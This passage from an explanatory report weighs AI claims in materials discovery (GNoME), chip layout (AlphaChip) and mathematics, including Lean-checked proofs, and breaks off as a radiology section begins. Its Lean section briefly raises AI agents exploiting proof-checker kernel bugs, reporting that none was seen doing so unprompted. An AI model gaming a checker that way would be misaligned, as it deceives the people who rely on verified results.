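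### From candidates to recipes

Researchers have started to build disorder into their predictions. *Dis-GEN* (2025) introduced a program that generates crystals in which several elements share a position. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes using networks like Jakob's to pick out the predictions that need slower, more careful modelling. Winn (2026), in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*, reports that an MIT method called CrysVCD aims to reduce the number of unusable designs before screening.

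Finding a way to make a predicted material remains difficult. The start-up Discovered Materials asked seven general-purpose AI models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers need for stacking chips. On the leaderboard of the company's *Material Discovery Bench*, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run by calculation. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* reports a total of more than 500 candidates, only one of which had a recipe that the benchmark's grader rated worth trying in a laboratory. The company designed the test and sells research of this kind, but it had little to gain from such a low number.

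GNoME's own crystals have been slow to reach laboratories. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's list with the ICSD and identified seventeen crystals that researchers had recently made. That is a minimum, since the ICSD does not contain every published compound. Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project, told Nature that researchers who do not adopt methods like these within a couple of years will fall behind. She may well be right, because chemists can use a list of candidates even if some entries are wrong.

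### The four checks

For GNoME and the A-Lab, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: not passed. Other groups have built programs of the same kind as GNoME, but that does not confirm its count of stable crystals. The A-Lab's own team confirmed the 36 compounds, although outside reviewers examined the work.
2. Holds on new cases: partly passed. Laboratories that were not following GNoME made 736 of its crystals. In the random sample of ten, however, every crystal had a known relative, and most of the list is probably disordered.
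3. Used by specialists: partly passed. GNoME helped to guide the synthesis of some caesium compounds, and researchers use its list as data. This falls short of routine use by the chemists who make new materials.
4. Promised effect seen: not passed for a tenfold expansion in known materials, since nobody has made the great majority of the crystals, or for the A-Lab's novel compounds, which its team no longer describes as new to science. Not passed for better batteries or superconductors either. DeepMind offered those only as possibilities, and three years is a short time for a new material to reach a product.

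## Chip layout: Google's disputed claim of superhuman design

Google's claim about chip design is harder to check than DeepMind's list of predicted crystals. DeepMind published its list, so chemists elsewhere could look for faults in it, but the main evidence for Google's claim comes from its own chips, whose designs it keeps secret. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a program that could lay out a section of a chip in under six hours, with layouts they called "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". In September 2024 Google named the program AlphaChip and called its layouts "superhuman". Researchers still dispute whether it does better than a method from the 1980s.

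### Macro placement

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, each with its own function, such as controlling memory. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and up to millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. In macro placement, an engineer or a program decides where the macros go. The macros must not overlap, and they must leave room for the cells and wires. Long wires use more power and slow signals down, and too many wires in one area may be impossible to route.

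Before anyone has routed the wires, designers can only estimate their length. For each set of connection points that a wire must join, the usual estimate is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) need a rectangle 3 units wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

Timing is harder to predict. If a signal has 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to arrive and takes 1,050, it is 50 picoseconds late. Engineers report both the worst such delay in a block and the total of all of them. A few slow paths often determine these figures, so a small layout change can alter them a lot. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and Mirhoseini and colleagues say engineers repeat this cycle for months.

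### How AlphaChip places the macros

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. It starts with an empty grid and places one macro at a time. A neural network gives each permitted grid cell a probability, and the program chooses a cell accordingly. After the last macro, a simpler method that treats wires like springs places clusters of standard cells. Only then does the program receive its reward:

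R = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The program adjusts its network to make well-rewarded choices more likely, then starts again. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip needs a great many attempts to learn.

The reward leaves out timing and power, although the announcement covered both. It is a quick proxy for the qualities engineers want, and it helps only if layouts that score well on it also make good chips.

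Before working on a new block, AlphaChip trains on other blocks, a stage called pre-training. For the main results, this took 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The six hours in the announcement covered only the time spent on each new block. Leaving out pre-training is reasonable for a company that uses the same pre-training for many blocks, but less so for someone with one chip to design.

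### The evidence in 2021

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with Google's engineers and with RePlAce, an academic program, on five TPU blocks. AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the engineers' on all five blocks. They had shorter wires on three blocks but a larger total delay on three. On one block, the total delay was 170 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and 98 for the engineers, and it is hard to call those results comparable.

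Nobody outside Google can repeat this comparison. In January 2022 Google released code for the method and one test circuit, an open-source processor called Ariane. It did not release the TPU blocks, and it supplied two important functions only in compiled form, which users can run but not read. Google says a second team within the company reproduced the results before the release.

### The critics' tests

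Much of the dispute concerns simulated annealing, one of the methods that Mirhoseini and colleagues said they had beaten. It starts with any layout and makes small changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape a mediocre layout that no single change would improve. As it runs, it accepts fewer bad changes. More computing time generally gives a better result, so a short or badly tuned run makes a weak baseline.

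Another group at Google concluded in 2022 that a better version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google refused to let them publish, and an internal committee judged that their experiments did not support their conclusions.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran the main outside test. Andrew Kahng had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and written an enthusiastic introduction to it, which he later retracted. The San Diego team rebuilt the missing parts of the code and tested it on public circuits. According to *Communications of the ACM* (2023), they found that human experts and simulated annealing did better than Google's method in most cases.

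Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has compared placement programs for more than 20 years, used the San Diego results to add Google's method to a chart covering 18 chips. In *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, Madden reports that Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce on average, while simulated annealing needed 17% more. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, compared running times from the same research. Google's method took 32.31 hours, simulated annealing took 12.5 hours, and a commercial tool from Cadence took three minutes.

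Several people on both sides have something to gain. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) discloses that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Google's authors say that Markov also helped write the unpublished Google paper, and they object that the 2024 version of Markov's critique mentioned neither connection. Cheng and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, and Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate. On the other side, Google rents out its TPUs. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini have founded a chip-design company, Ricursive, which investors valued at $4 billion in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI*, 2026). Jeff Dean, the *Nature* paper's senior author, has founded Discovery Loop, which will also work on chip design, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Experiments that anyone can rerun therefore deserve more weight than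 either side's assurances.

### Google's reply

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method as described in *Nature*. They objected mainly to the lack of pre-training. They compared this to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go and concluding that AlphaGo plays badly. On Ariane, a network without pre-training had taken 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in six.

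They also objected that Cheng and colleagues had used 26 experience collectors, the processes that try out placements for the network to learn from, instead of 512. The San Diego team had used eight GPUs instead of 16, and on all four circuits with published training records it had stopped training before the network finished learning. Its test circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, whereas Google's used 7 nanometres or less. Wires become congested at lower densities on the newer chips, so a reward tuned for one generation may not suit another.

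These objections were serious because pre-training was central to the method Google had announced, and a learning program with less experience and less time can easily do worse. The 2023 test therefore left open whether AlphaChip would have won under the conditions its developers used.

Goldie and colleagues also described a blind study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible for it ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Licence agreements with the vendors prevented Google from publishing the comparison in full.

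Google also kept using the method. It sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Its Axion processors contain another seven. Goldie and colleagues call it absurd to suggest that Google would put inferior layouts into a multibillion-dollar product to defend a research paper. They say the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the program, even after it was beating human experts on the measurements. Google DeepMind reports in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced chips.

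### The second San Diego test

Cheng and colleagues said in 2023 that they could not reproduce the pre-training because Google had not released the 20 blocks or the code for it. Goldie and colleagues answered that the released code had always allowed pre-training on other examples. In August 2024 Google released a network it had pre-trained on TPU blocks, which made a fairer test possible.

The San Diego team used this network in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They raised the number of collectors to 256, trained for up to twice as long as Google's instructions suggested, and added 7-nanometre circuits. They kept eight GPUs because Google researchers had recommended that set-up in 2022. The same researchers had found that extra collectors speed up training without changing the quality of the result.

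On Google's Ariane circuit, the team's run of AlphaChip achieved a proxy cost of 0.761 (lower is better), compared with 0.787 in Google's published run, which is good evidence that the team ran the program properly. Simulated annealing reached 0.750 and used 14% less wire by the usual estimate.

The main test used three circuits, each in three manufacturing technologies, and measured the layouts after commercial software had routed all the wires. The table compares AlphaChip, starting from Google's pre-trained network, with each alternative.

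| Alternative | Less wire than AlphaChip | Less total delay than AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

AlphaChip's layouts had slightly less total delay than those from simulated annealing but used more wire. The human experts spent less than 12 hours on each layout, and theirs had less total delay than AlphaChip's in all nine cases. The cases are not independent, since they come from only three circuits, but AlphaChip's results are far from superhuman.

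The methods also differed greatly in computing time. For one circuit, Cheng and colleagues estimate about 21,500 processor-hours for AlphaChip, 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's tool. These figures count each GPU as ten ordinary processors, as the original paper did.

Goldie and colleagues had complained that comparisons with the latest commercial software were unfair to a method from 2020. Cheng and colleagues reran one circuit with the 2019 version of Cadence's software. Its layout still used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's, although its total delay was somewhat larger.

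The second test answers most of the objections about training, but Google's network was trained on TPU blocks and may work better on those than on academic circuits. Cheng and colleagues also tried pre-training on altered versions of the Ariane circuit, which gave worse results than Google's network did. They left out a newer tool that Google now recommends for placing standard cells because they wanted to test the 2021 method, so their results are weaker evidence about the version Google uses today.

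The new results favoured Google on one technical point. Critics had suspected that AlphaChip gained an advantage from rough starting positions supplied by commercial software. The 2023 test seemed to support this, but removing those positions made no material difference in the second test.

### Does a better score mean a better chip?

Cheng and colleagues also took 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for one circuit and checked whether those with better proxy scores had better final measurements. The score's rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.40 with wire length, 0.09 with total delay and 0.05 with worst delay. Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this analysis that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, and that looking only at good layouts leaves out most of the range. Both points are fair, but engineers usually have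 to choose among good layouts, and for these the score barely predicted timing.

Other researchers have found similar problems. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* that the quick scores used in this research often do not match the quality of the finished design. *DiversePlace* (2026) therefore produces a varied set of good layouts for engineers to test further, instead of a single layout with the best score.

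Learning can still help with placement. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement*, Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg used a learned search to improve RePlAce's layouts. Their program beat simulated annealing on all 17 circuits in a public IBM collection and RePlAce on 16. They knew of no earlier learned program that had beaten RePlAce overall on those circuits. Their measure was again the proxy score, which was also used in an open contest on IBM circuits that naveenvenkat describes in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. Such a public contest allows a direct comparison of programs, but not yet of finished chips.

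### *Nature*'s review

In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that its editors were investigating. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original authors. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting". In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov objects that the addendum added results for only one more secret TPU block and resolved none of the main concerns. Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who had challenged the work, in 2022. He sued for wrongful termination and alleged research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny.

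*Nature*'s decision is relevant to whether the paper should stand, but outsiders still lack the data they would need to repeat the comparison with engineers.

### What Google's own use can show

Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the program produces layouts fit for manufacture, because mistakes in a chip are expensive. The number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25 over three generations, which suggests that engineers got some benefit from the tool.

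But this does not tell an outsider how often AlphaChip beats the alternatives. Suppose engineers try it on 100 blocks and keep its layout only for the 25 where it beats the human one. Every AlphaChip layout in the finished product would be better than the human version, even though the program lost on the other 75 blocks. To judge AlphaChip's actual record, an outsider would need to know how many of its layouts Google rejected, how much engineers changed the ones they kept, and how much effort went into the competing designs.

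The blind study avoids part of this problem because it counted losses and ties as well as wins. It is the best evidence for AlphaChip, and its result may hold for TPU blocks even though Cheng and colleagues found the opposite on public circuits. However, Google chose the blocks and ran the study, and nobody else can check how well it used the commercial programs. The same problem affects newer claims, such as OpenAI's report in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in its own chip, though that is a different task. Google could publish AlphaChip's results on the public circuits without revealing a TPU design. When Communications of the ACM asked for benchmark results in 2024, Google did not provide any.

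### The four checks

For AlphaChip, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: not passed. Cheng and colleagues matched Google's published score on Ariane, but they knew of no outside reproduction of the *Nature* paper's claims as of November 2025. Nobody can attempt the main comparison without the TPU blocks.
2. Holds on new cases: not passed on public circuits, where human experts had less total delay in all nine tests. Cannot be judged for Google's newer chips.
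3. Used by specialists: passed at Google, which has put AlphaChip layouts into three generations of TPU. MediaTek has extended the method, but there is little evidence of routine use elsewhere.
4. Promised effect seen: not passed for layouts as good as those of human experts on public circuits. Cannot be judged for Google's own chips, or for the thousands of hours of work that the method was supposed to save there.

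## Mathematics: a withdrawn announcement in 2025 and the proofs of 2026

Anyone with the skill or the right software can check a published proof, whereas outsiders cannot check Google's best evidence for AlphaChip. In mid-October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list of Erdős problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

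### Ten problems that people had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and often offered cash for the answers. Bloom started a website in 2023 to track the questions, and by August 2025 it listed nearly 1,000. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*).

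The claim grew as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it from a fairly modest first post to one by Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, who accurately wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", and according to The Decoder other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim.

GPT-5 had in fact done a good literature search. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and solutions to the questions in them are scattered across decades of journals. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved in the 20 months before September 2025, some of them because somebody had rediscovered an old proof. Sellke and a colleague, Mehtaab Sawhney, found ten such proofs in one burst of prompting GPT-5.

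Some critics went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", and that the blunder suggested OpenAI's path to superintelligence was becoming less clear. But GPT-5 had supplied references, and it was Weil who described the results as new solutions. Seven months later, another OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures.

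### The first original solutions

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a solution to Erdős problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes 728 as open but minor, and reports that another problem AI solved that month had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

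Researchers led by Google DeepMind then tried the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so problems were still often listed as open because nobody had looked hard enough. In May a second DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each.

A February test called First Proof used problems whose answers were harder to look up. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones) from their own current research. Expert reviewers judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from DeepMind's research agent Aletheia. The test was small, but its problems were typical of what mathematicians need to prove in a working week.

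### Unit distances, the Jacobian conjecture and fluid flow

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced what Quanta Magazine calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, so that for any ε > 0 it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n. This disproved the conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed.

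The arrangements came from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a streamlined version, and others improved on the result within weeks. One of the nine, Tim Gowers, wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

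In July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original. The counterexample has three variables and a constant nonzero determinant, but it sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Other people confirmed the result with a proof checker within a day. Liu points out that experts care most about the case of two variables, which remains open.

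The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations break down after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that it can. The proof uses forcing, an outside push on the fluid, such as from a propeller. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize problem allows forcing if it is mathematically smooth. But most experts leave forcing out when they state the problem, and Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* judged that OpenAI had solved the problem as written but not as many experts imagine it.

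People had supplied the main idea. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how forcing might break the equations, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was developing their approach with Alpöge and Anthropic's models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to forcing only after hearing about this work. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blowup without forcing, which answers the objection that OpenAI had used a loophole. AI did much of the work on that proof too, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

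### What a check in Lean guarantees

OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof with about 230,000 lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. In formal verification, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in such a language. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that the shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can use.

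Formalising a proof used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human project to do the same, wrote about it in Xena's *FLT* (2026) and acknowledged in the full title that Anthropic had done it first.

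A successful check means that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the kernel has no bug. People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem seems to say that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would never accept a proof of it, so somebody would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

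The formal statement can also be hard to read. Axiom, an AI company, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Stating the theorem alone takes around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

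In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 45% of them came with Lean code. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code, and revised fourteen. Lean code did not guarantee that a paper's main result had been checked. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

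Bugs in the kernel are a smaller worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that more of these bugs were found for a short time in 2026, because AI models had become good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. The usual safeguard is to run several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. On 20 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had been wrong (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

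### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number t, roughly one integer in ln t is prime. One can therefore estimate π(x), the number of primes up to x, as

π(x) ≈ ∫₂ˣ dt / ln t

The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this estimate is never more than a constant times √x · ln x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, while √x is 1,000. Riemann himself stated it using the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He proposed that all the function's zeros, apart from some "trivial" ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

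Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis did not produce a proof, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked a research version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the problem. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. That was a reasonable description of the new result, but more progress followed within three months. In October AI proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, which Aaronson says already carried most of the hypothesis's implications for number theory.

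Alpöge and Claude found the full proof between early October and mid-November. They started from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used for a related problem, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones separately. If it has an m-fold zero at each of N points, then

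m · N ≤ d

so N is at most d/m, and a larger m gives a tighter limit. Repeated zeros are a matter of derivatives, though, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

Alpöge had found a substitute that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude did most of the technical work. It proposed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift playing the role of one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested about √X lifts. Alpöge chose the problem and the strategy but admits to little mastery of the theory behind these later steps.

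Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. Volunteers had answered all four by the afternoon after the release, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

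| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. |
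| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. |

The answer to the first question was unusually strong because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement more than a year before the proof. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit what Claude could prove. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised version, which concerns a family of functions like zeta.

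On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, hurriedly posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which was produced without AI (Vakil, 2026, in *Hurried Announcement*). Vakil's colleague Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months. According to Torres, it is 940 pages long, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Volunteers had certified the far longer Lean proof in a day.

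### Expert beliefs that failed

Some of the year's results contradicted specialists' expectations. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ arithmetic operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value, since the answer alone has n² entries. OpenAI proved in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method and 4 for an exponent of 2.

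The best known method for multiplying two n-digit whole numbers took about n log n steps, and David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that this was widely believed to be the limit. OpenAI had just published an algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps. The gain is useless in practice, but it shows that the supposed limit was wrong.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. In finite dimensions the answer is yes, because every complex matrix has an eigenvector and maps the line through it into itself. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to the December article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed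 the argument, and proof checkers accepted a formal version.

Experts now disagree about how soon P versus NP will be solved. The problem, still open on 3 December 2026, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most specialists believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP). Aaronson calls it the "Final Boss" and wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Fortnow's argument is sensible, but Alpöge's proof took about six weeks from its first step, so the lack of a visible approach is weaker evidence than it used to be that a proof is far off. On the other hand, nobody knows how many famous problems the AI companies have tried without success.

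### Famous problems and the rest of mathematics

Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask, invent concepts, build theories and explain results to one another. People had posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, most of them decades earlier. Even on Bloom's list, more problems were open (652) than solved (565) in early August. AI has also begun to do some work beyond solving problems. Liu describes a system that created a framework to unify two problems, and another that found an error in a number theory paper after other models had reviewed it twelve times and found none. Liu helped to build both systems and chose the examples, so the examples show what is possible, not what usually happens.

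Explanation is furthest behind. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only once they can reconstruct its ideas, which will probably take years. Terence Tao, who helped to explain the Jacobian counterexample, describes a range from readable proofs to those that exist only in Lean, and puts the Riemann proof at the Lean end. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that researchers had started using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

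Mathematicians draw very different conclusions for their own work. Noga Alon of Princeton, who solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects the proof to be remembered as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. In September, other mathematicians founded an Association for Human Mathematics to protect the subject as a human endeavour.

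Wouter van Doorn, who solves Erdős problems alongside a job in customer service, is less gloomy. Van Doorn thinks language models are clearly better at mathematics, but still turns their proofs into simpler and more general ones. People can still contribute in this way, though perhaps not for long, since models could learn to simplify proofs too. Liu accepts that nobody knows whether mathematicians will still be needed, and argues that because of this uncertainty, the community should protect those who prefer to work without AI.

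### The four checks

For GPT-5's ten Erdős problems and the AI proofs that followed, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: passed for the Riemann hypothesis, the unit distance result and the Jacobian counterexample, which people outside the companies checked. Not passed for OpenAI's October manuscripts as a group, since about half had no verification when they came out.
2. Holds on new cases: passed for the ability to solve problems that other people chose, including the First Proof lemmas. The success rate is still modest, as Li and colleagues found with their unresolved problems.
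3. Used by specialists: passed. Research mathematicians use AI to find proofs and to check their own papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow.
4. Promised effect seen: not passed for the 2025 announcement, because GPT-5 had found other people's solutions. Passed for the 2026 proofs, which settled the questions they set out to settle. The Riemann proof also turned hundreds of results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" into theorems.

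## Radiology: the 2016 prediction and the trials since

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, heard that AI was about to overtake them ten years before mathematicians did. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that nobody else on stage objected. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, according to The New Republic. He added that it might take ten. (Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers.)

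Gans separates the remark into a prediction and a recommendation. Hinton predicted that AI would read images better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest. Whether to stop training radiologists, as he recommended, also depends on how many scans doctors order, what else radiologists do and who answers for mistakes. In 2023 Hinton estimated that AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. Two years later he told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He also said he expected radiologists to work more efficiently with AI.

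### Sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve

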